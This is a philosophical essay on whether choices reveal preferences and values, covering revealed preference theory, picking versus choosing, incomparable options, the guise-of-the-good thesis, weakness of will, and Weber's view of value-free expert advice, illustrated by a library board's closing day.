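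The claim that choices reveal preferences can be made so weak that it rules nothing out. If someone takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple, no ranking of the three fruits fits her choices, because it would have to be circular. But a ranking can fit if each fruit is described together with the alternative on offer. There are then six options instead of three, such as an apple when the alternative was a pear and a pear when the alternative was an apple. Each option appears on only one menu, so no two choices can conflict, and any ranking that puts the three options she took above the three she left will fit. If she chooses differently from the same menu on different days, adding the date to each description removes that conflict too.

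By this method, every possible sequence of choices reveals a ranking, but we can no longer learn anything about apples from it. We cannot use it to predict what she will choose the next time she sees a fruit bowl, and nothing she could have done would have shown it to be wrong.

Neumann avoids this extreme because he admits only features that are relevant to the decision. Whether an apple is the last one matters to a polite guest, while the date usually does not. But we can't tell which features are relevant from the description alone. We have to know what the guest cares about, which is the kind of outside knowledge Sen said we need. Neumann's reply shows how the guest's choices can be consistent, but it doesn't show that we can infer her preferences from those choices alone.

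### Mental states or patterns of choice

Philosophers of economics still disagree about what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2015), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the two main positions mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalists think preferences are real states of mind, while behaviourists think the word "preference" only redescribes what people do.

Daniel Hausman, a mentalist, defends his earlier view in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) that preferences in economics are subjective, total, comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they rank options as the person understands them, so Sam's preference is about avocado cream. They are total because they take in everything that influences the choice except beliefs and limits on the available options. The man who visits his tedious aunt purely from duty therefore prefers to go, in Hausman's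 sense.

Hausman uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice, which may rest on a whim and collapse as soon as the person thinks about it. His use of the word therefore gives little support to the third step of the argument, that a preference is a value commitment. He also treats the rule that people choose what they most prefer as a modeling assumption, which is useful for explaining markets but, he grants, has exceptions.

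Erik Angner disputes both Hausman's account of what economists mean by "preference" and his claim that they are right to mean it. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Angner thinks that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference, and he values Hausman's account only as one useful model of the theory. He also took Hausman to be committed to an implausible psychology, in which people weigh countless partial evaluations to reach a total one. Hausman replies that nobody could do this for every possible option, that complete rankings are an idealisation, and that economists need no theory of how people would form them. He concedes that some of his wording invited Angner's reading. They now disagree more about whether economists need a definition of preference than about how people think.

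In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma, who defends a form of behaviourism, describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. If the options are simply "coffee" and "tea", no strict ranking fits her choices. Indifference doesn't fit either, because she would have chosen the same drink each day even if her flatmate had mislaid it. To get a consistent ranking, an economist must use more detailed options, such as "tea on a day with an important meeting", and probably include how good the coffee is and whether the milk is running low.

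People rarely have attitudes to anything so detailed. Thoma likes coffee and wants to be calm. When the two conflict, she may weigh them and choose tea without also ranking tea-with-a-meeting above coffee-with-a-meeting. She concludes that the consistent preferences in decision theory are best understood as patterns of choice. This view also lets economists apply the theory to people who choose in very different ways, and even to rats and pigeons, without settling what goes on in their heads.

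If Thoma is right, the second step of the argument is backwards, because a decision cannot rest on a preference that merely summarizes decisions. A person's decision may still rest on her liking for coffee or her wish to be calm, but these everyday attitudes do not always match what she does.

One of Beck's two main disagreements with Thoma is about causes. Economists often explain a choice by citing a preference, but if the preference is just the choice, it cannot be the cause, because an event cannot cause itself. A behaviourist might answer that one choice can cause another. For example, someone's choice of coffee over tea might cause her to choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. Beck replies that if something changed the first choice but nothing else about her, whatever had inclined her to coffee would still be there, and she would presumably still choose the coin toss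 for coffee. So a common cause explains both choices better. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, gives the behaviourist a different answer, that a preference explains a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern and need not cause it.

Beck's other point is about how economists describe options. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that these descriptions must take account of what people believe, but holds that they need not mention motives. Under her test, a feature belongs in the description if believing it was absent would change the person's choice. Beck argues that the choice would change because the person's motives respond to that feature, so the test collects information about motives without calling it that.

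Thoma can answer that the test covers only what the person would do and leaves the reason open. But the reason sometimes matters, as in a case Beck borrows from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist could eventually tell them apart by watching what each does once the neighbours start to contribute. Beck argues that Tony's regret is already evidence of his preference before then, which is easy to understand if preferences are states of mind.

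Beck suggests that a preference could be whatever mechanism in a person leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, though she may be unaware of most of it. His case against Thoma therefore doesn't require people to rank detailed options consciously. This is a reasonable account of what economists measure, but it makes preferences even less like what people would call their values.

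### When the claim is informative

"Every choice reveals a preference" is true by definition if a preference is any ranking that puts the chosen option first, and if one may adjust the options, beliefs and norms afterwards until such a ranking exists. In this sense, the library board's vote for a Sunday closing reveals that it ranked a Sunday closing first, which adds nothing to the fact that it voted that way.

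To learn more from the vote, one has to fix the descriptions in advance and look at several choices. Suppose a critic says that the board puts Christian observance first, while the chair says that it closes on the quietest day. Both accounts predict the same vote as long as Sunday is the quietest day. If Wednesday becomes quieter and the board moves the closing to Wednesday, the critic has probably misjudged the board. If the board keeps to Sunday, the chair has to explain why. She might cite a staff contract that the board could not change in time, which others can check. But her account no longer predicts anything if she says that "quietest" meant the day with the fewest children, then changes the meaning again next year.

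Hausman similarly argues that a past vote for one candidate over another helps predict a vote between two new candidates only if it is evidence of what the voter thinks about their policies and personalities. To make the prediction, we have to infer which consequences the voter cares about and which candidate she believes will bring them about. This inference can be informative because it can be wrong about either.

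The five-step argument needs a claim that covers every decision and is informative about what people care about. The definitional version covers every decision, but we learn from it only what people chose. The informative version often reveals what matters to people, but it has exceptions. Hausman mentions people who settle for something good enough when they could have had better. Rubinstein and Salant show that if someone takes the first satisfactory item on a list, her choices still fit a ranking, but one with only two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If she finds two satisfactory coats on a rail, her ranking explains why she bought one of them, but she chose that one over the other because she came to it first.

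## Choices made without a preference

The shopper who took the first of two satisfactory coats decided to buy it without preferring it to the other. If that description is right, the second step of the five-step argument, that every decision rests on a preference, is false as stated.

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call selection without a preference "picking". A person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when she is indifferent between the options but takes one anyway. In their standard example, a supermarket shopper may choose tomato soup over mushroom because she likes it better, but she then has to pick one can of tomato from a dozen identical ones. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, finds picking throughout ordinary life, even in the voting booth, and thinks it sometimes makes sense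 for government officials too.

Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from other ways of deciding without a clear reason: acting on a hunch, acting on a brute desire and tossing a coin. A shopper with a hunch suspects that the left-hand can is fresher, though she couldn't say why, so she ranks it higher. If she has a brute desire for it, she prefers it for no reason. If she tosses a coin and it lands heads, her decision to go by the coin gives her a reason to take the left-hand can. A shopper who picks has none of these. Stone thinks that her selection still has a cause, as all behaviour does, but one unrelated to reasons.

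### Buridan's ass

Some philosophers have denied that anyone can pick without a preference. In the traditional puzzle, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical haystacks and starves because it has no more reason to go to one than to the other. The ass is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher who never wrote about it. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) recounts an earlier example from Al-Ghazali, in which a man faces two equally tempting dates and can take only one. Al-Ghazali thought the man would obviously take one, and concluded that people must be able to differentiate between similar things.

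Leibniz disagreed. He held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and he accepted that the ass would starve if the case were possible. But he thought it was impossible, because perceptions too small to notice always incline the will one way. A defender of the second step can make the same argument about the soup. Shoppers tend to take products from the middle of a display rather than the ends, so perhaps the woman who thinks she is indifferent has a slight preference for the middle.

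However, an influence on her hand need not be a preference. The can's position may explain why she reached for it even if she does not rank it above its neighbour and would happily swap the two at the till. If anything that tips a selection counts as a "preference", the second step is true only by definition. Champagne also rejects hidden influences, but because he thinks that adding a cause such as the can's visibility turns picking into choosing. He would rather accept that people have a special power to pick. This seems unnecessary, because Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition excludes selections determined by differences in preference but allows selections with other causes.

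Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, asks separately whether a person can pick an option that is no better than the others and whether doing so is rational, and argues that it is both possible and perfectly reasonable.

Nicholas Rescher, who wrote a history of the puzzle, thought that reason required a random selection. Strickland (2005) sets out Rescher's argument in *God's problem of multiple choice*. The man with the dates can take neither and get nothing. He can get a date by using a procedure that favours one of them, but this is irrational because nothing justifies favouring it. Or he can select at random and get a date without being irrational in this way.

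Strickland agrees with Rescher's conclusion but not with his argument, because it assumes that selecting brings a reward. Suppose a gunman asks a man which temple he would like to be shot through, and will not fire until the man answers. The man should refuse to answer, but Rescher's list includes only failing to select because neither option is preferable, not deliberately refusing. Strickland argues instead that the ass has a third option, starving, which it has already rejected. Starving through indecision would bring about the outcome it likes least, so it is more rational to let something external settle the matter, such as drawing lots, which the philosopher Otto Neurath called an "auxiliary motive".

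In *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, Shao (2025) reports Chislenko's objection that someone who tosses a coin to choose between two dates must first select a coin and decide which date is heads. If she tosses another coin to make these choices, she faces the same problem again. If she can make them without a coin, she could have taken a date without one.

Shao replies that a coin can be worth using because it reduces regret. Suppose one of two restaurants would be worth 10 to you and the other 5, but you have forgotten which is which. Each has an expected utility of 7.5, minus some amount for the regret you would feel if you chose badly. If you would blame yourself less after a coin toss, you subtract less, and tossing the coin has the highest expected utility. You then prefer the coin to the other methods of deciding, but you still have no preference between the restaurants.

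Rescher allowed the human mind to serve as the randomizing device when little is at stake. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), a blog post on his essay, objects that people who try to produce random numbers in their heads show marked biases. This matters if a selection has to be random, as in a lottery meant to treat rival claimants fairly. But a selection can be biased without resting on a preference. A right-handed man choosing between two dates may usually take the one on the right without caring which he eats.

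### Intending without preferring

Picking is also a problem for the view that an intention is just a preference, or a judgement that one option is preferable. Suppose a driver knows two equally good routes to the airport. The night before her flight, she settles on the coast road. She now intends to take it, and she bases other plans on that intention, such as buying petrol at a garage along the way.

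If her intention were a judgement that the coast road is better, she would have changed her mind about the roads without learning anything new about them, which is not how a rational person forms a judgement. If her intention were instead a preference for the coast road, she would prefer it while still judging the two roads equally good, although people normally prefer what they judge to be better. She might prefer to do whatever she has decided to do, but most people who settle on a road are thinking about the road, not about their own decisions.

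The driver may well come to prefer the coast road once she has arranged to buy petrol there, because changing her plan would be a nuisance. But this preference results from her decision, so the decision cannot have rested on it.

### When a small improvement doesn't help

The soup cans are a case of indifference, in which the options are equally good. People also lack a preference when they cannot say that either option is better or that the two are equal. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a way to tell these cases apart, now often called the small-improvement test. If one of two identical cans becomes a penny cheaper, a shopper who was indifferent will take it. But if she is choosing between a career in law and a career in music, and neither seems better, she will probably still be undecided after the law firm adds fifty pounds to its salary offer.

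Let A be the original law career, A+ the same career with the extra fifty pounds, and B the career in music.

1. A+ is better than A.
2. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

Since A and B are not equal and neither is better than the other, Raz concluded that they cannot be compared. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) accepts that reasons can fail to settle hard choices, but thinks the options may still be comparable. On her view they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

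The third premise is the weak point. Perhaps A+ is better than B but the woman cannot tell, because she doesn't know how either career would turn out. Chang rejects ignorance as an explanation of hard choices. Her best-known example is a drinker who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. The drinker knows how both taste, yet may find that neither tastes better and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Other philosophers answer that "tastes better" is vague, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the improved tea tastes better than the coffee. On any of these accounts, the drinker can order the coffee without ranking it above the tea.

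Champagne thinks there is no need to distinguish between identical and different options here, because one can adjust any two options until a person desires them equally. This assumes that the two careers can be adjusted in that way, which the small-improvement test calls into question. If fifty pounds makes no difference, and neither does another fifty, there may be no salary at which the person desires the two careers equally.

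Incomparable options make the counterexample more important, because they show that people can lack a preference even when a great deal is at stake. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live. She loves both, and a small difference in their chances of survival would not settle which to save. Her decision involves some of her deepest values, but it does not show that she ranked one child above the other.

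### An experiment with donations

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary decisions with consequential ones in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They recruited 20 people and analysed data from 18. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to support each of 50 real non-profit organisations with a $1,000 donation. In each of 360 trials, they then saw two of the organisations and pressed a key for the left or the right one. In "deliberate" trials, they chose which organisation might receive $1,000. In "arbitrary" trials, each organisation might receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The donations were real, although a lottery determined which trials counted.

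In deliberate trials, participants took 2.33 seconds on average and chose the organisation they had rated higher 91% of the time. In arbitrary trials, they took 0.99 seconds and chose it 52% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They took longer when the two organisations had similar ratings in deliberate trials, but not in arbitrary ones.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp to look for the readiness potential, a gradual build-up of negative voltage before a movement. Some scientists have taken this signal as a sign that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. The researchers found it clearly in arbitrary trials but not in deliberate ones. A later signal, more closely tied to moving the hand, was the same in both. Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations in brain activity settle arbitrary decisions, while the values people attach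 to the options settle deliberate ones.

For the second step, the key presses are better evidence than the brain recordings. Participants preferred some organisations to others throughout, but in arbitrary trials these preferences had almost no effect on which key they pressed. A person can therefore prefer one option to another and still make a decision that doesn't rest on that preference. The slight exception was that when the two ratings were far apart, participants pressed the key for their favourite in 54% of arbitrary trials, although the researchers had urged them not to let their preferences guide them.

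The recordings give weaker support to the idea that the two kinds of decision work differently. The sample was small, and one analysis did not establish whether the readiness potential was absent from deliberate trials or only weak. The explanation based on random fluctuations is also disputed. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* describes the evidence for it as only indirect so far. The experiment does not bear on incomparable options, because the ratings in every pair differed by at least one point and nothing was at stake in the arbitrary trials.

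### Values one level up

A defender of the second step can accept all this and reply that picking still rests on values. The shopper wants soup, so she prefers having any of the cans to having none. She also judges the differences between them too small to matter. The participants in the experiment presumably preferred pressing some key to letting the trial time out.

This is true, and it explains why the shopper leaves with a can, but not why she takes this can rather than the one beside it. Either would have satisfied her wish for soup equally well. The defender might say that taking this particular can was only how she carried out her decision to buy soup, not a decision itself. But anyone who follows Simon in counting a typist's reflex as a decision must also count picking a can, and the mother in Styron's novel certainly makes a decision.

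Other people may dispute the judgement that a difference doesn't matter. Suppose the library board finds that Tuesday and Wednesday are equally quiet and picks Tuesday for the weekly closing. The board can truthfully say that it did not prefer Wednesday's visitors to Tuesday's. But if a group for deaf children can meet only on Tuesdays, their parents will object that the days were never interchangeable. They are objecting that the board compared the days by visitor numbers alone, and the board cannot answer them by saying it had no preference.

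A weaker version of the second step therefore still holds. People who decide something usually prefer the options they take seriously to those they have ruled out, and those preferences may reflect their values. But the fact that someone took an option does not show that she preferred it to every option she passed up. A critic who wants to find the board's values in its Tuesday closing has to look at how the board drew up its list of days and what it counted as a relevant difference.

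## Whether people always see some good in what they do

In the third step of the five-step argument, a preference for one option over another counts as a value commitment. Many preferences seem too shallow for this. Someone may prefer a window seat, or feel like popping every bubble in a sheet of bubble wrap, without any view about what is worth having. But according to a long tradition in philosophy, nobody wants or does anything without seeing some good in it. If that is right, even the shallowest preference involves a small value judgement.

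Philosophers call the thesis that people always see some good in what they do "the guise of the good", after a medieval formula that whatever we desire, we desire under the guise of the good. Francesco Orsi's *The Guise of the Good* (2023) traces its history from Socrates and Plato through Aquinas and Kant to Elizabeth Anscombe, who rediscovered it in the twentieth century after relative neglect.

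### What the thesis claims

In its usual form, the thesis is that people see whatever they desire or intentionally do as good in at least one respect. Orsi's survey article *The Guise of the Good* sets out what most defenders agree on. "Good" covers any favourable evaluation, such as pleasant, useful, beautiful, fair or the lesser evil. The thing need not really be good, and the person may think it bad overall. Defenders also take the thesis to describe what desire or action essentially is, not just a pattern that most people happen to fit.

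Some philosophers add the converse, that people desire whatever they see as good. Depression is a problem for this claim, since a depressed man may see that it would be good to ring a friend and feel no desire to do it. But his case doesn't count against the original thesis, that people see some good in whatever they desire.

Defenders of the thesis disagree about what it covers. Sergio Tenenbaum applies it to desires as well as intentions, Joseph Raz applies it to intentions but not to desires, and Donald Davidson was mainly concerned with intentional action. The difference matters when someone has a desire but doesn't act on it. Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, quote an example from Gary Watson. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees no value in the injury. If he doesn't act on the desire, it is a counterexample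 to a thesis about desire but not to one about action.

Raz and Tenenbaum also disagree about what it is to see something as good. Raz thinks it is a belief, though the person need not have it in mind at the time. Tenenbaum thinks a desire is an appearance of the good, which can persist even when the person believes the thing isn't good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. In the same way, hitting his opponent might look good to the squash player while he believes there is nothing good about it.

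This is a sensible account of the squash player, but it gives little support to the third step. Someone who has measured the lines is not committed to the view that they are unequal, even if they still look unequal. Likewise, a man to whom violence briefly looks attractive is not committed to the view that it has value.

### The case for it

Anscombe argued that an action is intentional when a certain kind of "why?" question applies to it. If someone asks a man why he shot the sheriff, "to avoid arrest" is the right kind of answer, but a description of the pressure on the trigger is not. She then imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, not for anything, but that he just wants it. Anscombe thought we would try to find out what seemed desirable about the mud. If he told us that anything can be an object of desire and he merely happens to want this, she thought he would be talking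 nonsense.

We stop asking people why they are doing something when they give what Anscombe called a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is attractive about it. Tenenbaum's handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good* gives the example of someone pumping water. If she says she is doing it so that the water will flow a mile further south, we still want to know why, but if she says that the children there have no clean water, we don't need to ask anything else.

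This is good evidence about what makes an action understandable to other people, but people might sometimes act in ways nobody can understand. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though not to hear music or news. Quinn thought such an urge could not make the man's behaviour rational. An opponent can agree that the behaviour is bizarre and still insist that the man wants the radios on.

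Davidson's argument concerned practical reasoning. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) discusses Davidson's example of a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. The cook wants "I improve the taste of the stew" to be true, and he believes that adding sage will improve it. Nothing about whether to add sage follows from these two statements. If we replace the first with "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", the two together do support adding sage. Davidson therefore took an evaluative sentence to be the natural expression of a desire. He concluded that when someone acts for a reason, there is from that person's point of view "something to be said for the action".

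Velleman replies that a desire is not a judgement. A belief aims at truth, which is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am". If desire aimed at the good in the same way, nobody could desire a thing while thinking of it as worthless, yet people in silly or self-destructive moods do exactly that. All that desire requires, in Velleman's view, is that its object seem attainable. This is a strong objection to treating every desire as a value judgement. But a person could still need such a judgement in order to act for a reason, which is what Raz (2008), in *On The Guise of the Good*, tries to show. Raz begins with three premises:

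1. Intentional actions are actions that people perform for reasons, as they see those reasons.
2. To specify the intention in an action is to identify central features of the reasons for it.
3. Reasons for an action are facts which establish that the action has some value.

Raz concludes that people act intentionally in, and because of, a belief that there is some good in what they do.

In support of the first premise, Raz points out that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and are guided by their beliefs about it, which suggests that they approve of something in it. For the third, he imagines that Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life. If Ben knew that people below would seize him, torture him and then kill him, he would see no reason to jump. Raz infers that Ben could not recognise reasons without some grasp of what makes survival worth having, even though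 it would be odd to ask Ben whether there is any good in saving his life, and "it will save my life" might therefore seem a complete reason without any appeal to value.

Raz thinks that the first premise is too broad, because people run their fingers through their hair intentionally but for no reason. He therefore limits the thesis to actions done with an "independent intention", which is one that a person can have when she isn't carrying it out, such as an intention to fly to New York next week. This restriction hardly weakens the five-step argument, because a committee that closes a library does so deliberately.

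### Weakness of will

Raz concludes only that people see some good in what they do. Someone can see some good in tea without judging it better than coffee, but preferring tea means ranking it above coffee. To turn every preference into a value judgement, the third step needs the stronger thesis that people prefer one thing to another only if they judge it better.

Weakness of will, or *akrasia*, is the obvious difficulty for such a thesis. A weak-willed person intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better. Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens. Davidson thought that it does, and in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) he set out three principles that are each plausible but seem to conflict:

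1. If someone wants to do x more than y and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their judgement of what would be better.

Suppose a smoker judges that it would be better not to smoke. The second principle implies that she wants to refrain more than she wants to smoke, and the first then implies that she will not smoke. But the third implies that she might smoke anyway.

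Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgements. The smoker judges that abstaining is better "all things considered", meaning in light of all the reasons she has weighed. But she also judges "all-out", without that qualification, that smoking is better, and she acts on this second judgement. Tenenbaum (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, thinks this fits the common view of weakness of will, because holding both judgements is possible but irrational.

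The solution makes the principles consistent, but the only evidence that the smoker made an all-out judgement may be that she lit the cigarette. If you asked her whether smoking was better, she would say no. The ordinary form of the thesis gives a simpler explanation, which is that she sees some good in smoking, the pleasure, but thinks the harm outweighs it.

People can also prefer one option without judging it better, even when they aren't being weak-willed. Tenenbaum mentions a donor who thinks that giving to Oxfam is just as good as giving to the American Heart Association but would rather give to the Heart Association. Even Davidson's second principle allows this. Under that principle, people who judge one thing better than another also want it more, but the converse doesn't follow.

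### Spite, Satan and despair

Other critics argue that people sometimes see no good in what they do. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker pointed out that people who feel jealous, rejected or frustrated often want precisely to harm someone. For example, a jilted lover lashes out, or a man whose day has gone badly decides he might as well ruin the little he has accomplished.

Boyle and Lavin redescribe these cases. They say the lover wants to get even, and that anyone who thinks of an act as evening the score sees some good in it, though perhaps from a warped idea of justice. This is convincing about revenge, but less so about the man who ruins his day's work, whom they have to treat as acting out a fantasy of revenge on the day itself. They suggest that a sadist, who has no score to settle, wants pleasure or power. A defender of the thesis can probably find some such good in any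 example, but the easier this is, the less the thesis rules out. Boyle and Lavin accept that examples won't settle the question, and defend the thesis as part of an Aristotelian theory of how living things move themselves.

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the defeated Satan cries "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought that even he could give a desirability characterisation, that is, say what is good about the thing he wants. If someone asked him what was good about evil, he might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that by rejecting it he keeps his liberty. Velleman objects that a Satan who pursues liberty and glory is still pursuing goods, which makes him a lover of the good and "a rather sappy Satan". Velleman thinks the real Satan wants what he rightly believes to be unworthy of approval.

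In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, a chapter of the recent collection *Engaging Raz*, Kirwin doubts that anyone who has spent much time with a person who ruthlessly pursues liberty and glory would find that person sappy. Anscombe's reading of Satan is coherent and describes many real villains. But Velleman claims that Satan need not have seen any good in what he did, and Anscombe's reading shows only that he might have.

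In Velleman's own, more ordinary example, a man in despair after a terrible disappointment smashes some crockery. He does it because it is worthless, and he would avoid it if it seemed a good thing to do. He is not even trying to feel better, since that would strike him as one more absurd project. Fremstedal (2023) reports that Velleman and others see despair as almost a paradigm of "diabolic evil", the pursuit of the bad because it is bad.

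In *The Guise of the Bad* (2016), Raz argues that someone who tries to do a thing because it is bad wants to defy the limits of thought by treating as a reason something that cannot be one. This person may irrationally come to believe that badness counts in favour of the act, which would be an exception to the thesis. Or the belief may be self-deception and the urge to defy may explain the act, in which case he isn't acting for a reason and the thesis doesn't apply. This account fits someone rebelling against the limits of thought better than it fits the man with the crockery, who has no interest in them.

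Defenders of the thesis can use Velleman's concession that even in despair, a person who acts for reasons must care about doing what makes sense, and that smashing things makes sense given the mood. Kirwin counts this as enough for a broad version of the thesis, on which people see their actions as in some way supported by their reasons. That may save the thesis, but seeing that an act fits one's mood is very different from having a view about what is worth having. In *How Sinful Is Sin?*, Taliaferro and Knuths (2023) defend a different wording, that people do what appears to them good or the least bad act available. This covers someone whose options are all grim, but not someone who picks the worst option on purpose.

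### Anger, infants and animals

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *Arational Actions* (1991), described things people do out of emotion without any further purpose. An angry woman may smash dishes knowingly and intentionally, but not to relieve her anger or make a point.

Raz treats such acts as marginal. He thinks that acts can be more or less intentional, and that anger loosens a person's control over what she does, so her act is less than fully intentional. If the same loss of control explains why the act falls outside the thesis, then the act is an exception but does not refute the thesis. This is plausible when someone kicks a chair in a flash of temper, but less so when she first sets aside her grandmother's plates and then smashes only the cheap ones, because she seems to be in good control. A defender of the thesis could say that she sees something satisfying in the crash, but Raz was trying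 to avoid that redescription.

Infants and animals raise a different problem for the view that every desire contains a belief about value. A baby wants a rattle long before she has the concept of something being worth wanting. Velleman asks how anyone could teach a child that concept except by disciplining desires the child already has. The objection is serious, but Raz avoids it by limiting his thesis to intentions and to creatures with the relevant concepts.

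Tenenbaum instead argues that "good" need not be part of what the baby thinks. Someone can believe that it is raining without also thinking that "it is raining" is true, and in the same way a baby might take holding the rattle to be good just by wanting to hold it. Jennifer Hawkins suggests that infants have "evaluative impressions", in which reaching for something feels as if it makes sense. These replies may well succeed, but they require so little for seeing something as good that a cat might do it when it stalks a mouse, and nobody would say that the cat had committed itself to a value.

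### Reasons that a person does not think are good ones

Kieran Setiya, in *Sympathy for the Devil* (2010), gives a general argument against the thesis. "He bought the car because it was red" can be true even if the colour did nothing to justify the purchase. Setiya argues that putting such a statement in the first person does not change what follows from it. So a person can believe "I am doing this because of p" without believing that p justifies it at all.

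Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be compatible even if nobody can sensibly believe both about herself. It may be raining while Ann doesn't believe it, but she can't sensibly think "it is raining and I don't believe it". Setiya therefore can't infer what people can believe about their own actions from what may be true of them. The reply exposes a gap in Setiya's argument, but it doesn't show that the state of mind he describes is impossible.

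Setiya's examples suggest that people can act without seeing any good in what they do. In one, a smoker who has resolved to quit at midnight smokes a pack that evening because he won't be able to tomorrow. He doesn't expect to enjoy it, and he thinks that tomorrow's abstinence is no reason to smoke tonight. Someone who believes that people always see some good in what they do might answer as Raz does about Jamie, who goes to his window to look at a horrific accident although he knows that the sight will sicken him. Raz argues that Jamie could have resisted, so he must see some value in looking, such as relief from the urge, and is not being honest with himself. But this argument depends on the assumption that people who could resist an urge give in only if they see some value in doing so, which is what Setiya denies.

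Kirwin agrees with Setiya that such people see no good in what they do and that they do it intentionally. But the smoker may ask himself in exasperation, "Why are you doing this?", as he would ask somebody else, and his original answer no longer satisfies him. Kirwin concludes that he is alienated from his action and not fully its author. She thinks the thesis is true of intentional action at its best, and that both these cases and weakness of will fall short of that.

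This version of the thesis seems the most defensible because it doesn't require explaining away what the smoker sincerely says. But the third step depends on the claim that people always see some good in what they do, and this version allows a person to act on a preference without seeing any good in the act.

### Wanting and valuing

Addiction shows most clearly how much wanting something can differ from valuing it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared three addicts who crave the same drug equally. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. If choosing something is enough for preferring it, all three prefer the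 drug when they take it, but their attitudes to taking it are quite different.

Frankfurt explained the difference in terms of desires about desires. Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that a person might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. He proposed that the unwilling addict's craving conflicts with his values, meaning the ends and principles that a person, when calm and honest with himself, would say make for a good and defensible life. For Watson, the squash player wants his opponent injured but does not value the injury at all. Another of his examples is a man who thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. This man does not see the pleasure of sex as a point in its favor, because he thinks that pleasure from such a source makes things worse.

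A defender of the guise of the good can accept nearly all of this. The unwilling addict may see some good in the relief the drug will bring and still not value taking it. Seeing some good in a thing requires much less than valuing it in Watson's sense, and "value commitment" suggests something closer to valuing.

### What a preference commits a person to

Suppose Raz is right that everyone who acts with an independent intention believes there is some good in the act. Then the third step is true of such actions in a modest sense, because anyone who acts on a preference judges something favourably. But the judgement may concern only her own comfort, and she may believe that stronger reasons count against the act, as the weak-willed smoker does. The good she sees may also have little to do with what other people notice about the action. A librarian who locks the doors every Sunday may think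 the closing foolish and see good only in keeping her job. She acts on a value, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that she values a quiet Sunday.

Even if people sometimes act without seeing any good in what they do, institutions can rarely use this to claim that their decisions are value-neutral. The exceptions mostly involve urges, rage, despair and inattention, and a library board that debates its opening hours for an evening is rarely in any of these states. Its members probably each see some good in the day they vote for, even if they see different goods. It is easier to tell what the board as a whole stands for from the reasons it gives than from its preference. If it announces that it closes on Sunday to serve the greatest number of readers, residents can ask why it doesn't use the same test to decide which branch gets new books. They would have no such test to point to if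 the board merely preferred Sunday.

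## Whether experts can advise without values

Suppose the library board hires a statistician to find out which day is quietest and what each possible closing would cost. She reports the facts, and the board uses its values to decide what to do. This is consistent with the claim that facts alone never settle a decision, since the statistician is not asked to make one. But some critics argue that she cannot even report the facts without making value judgements of her own.

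### Weber and Robbins on means and ends

In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, Max Weber defended a division of labour between scientists and the people they advise. He thought a scientist could tell people whether their plan will achieve their end, what side effects to expect, what else they value they will have to give up, and whether their aims conflict. But the choice belongs to the person who has to act. Weber knew that scientists' values influence what they study, and he had strong political opinions himself, but he objected to scholars who presented such opinions as findings.

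The economist Lionel Robbins brought Weber's view into English-language economics in 1932. He held that economics is neutral between ends and deals with facts that anyone can check, while ethics deals with valuations and obligations. In one of his examples, which Mongin discusses, an economist can study consumers' preference for pork without judging whether eating pork is good or bad.

The rule works best when the client knows what she wants. Weber thought a scholar could set out a trade unionist's values as a consistent and fairly complete system without endorsing any of them. Mongin objects that if the unionist's value judgements conflict, logic shows only that he must give up at least one, and the scholar may be tempted to keep the ones she shares. An adviser can have the same problem. If the board says it wants to serve as many readers as possible and also to be fair to small groups,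 the statistician has to ask which matters more or decide for herself.

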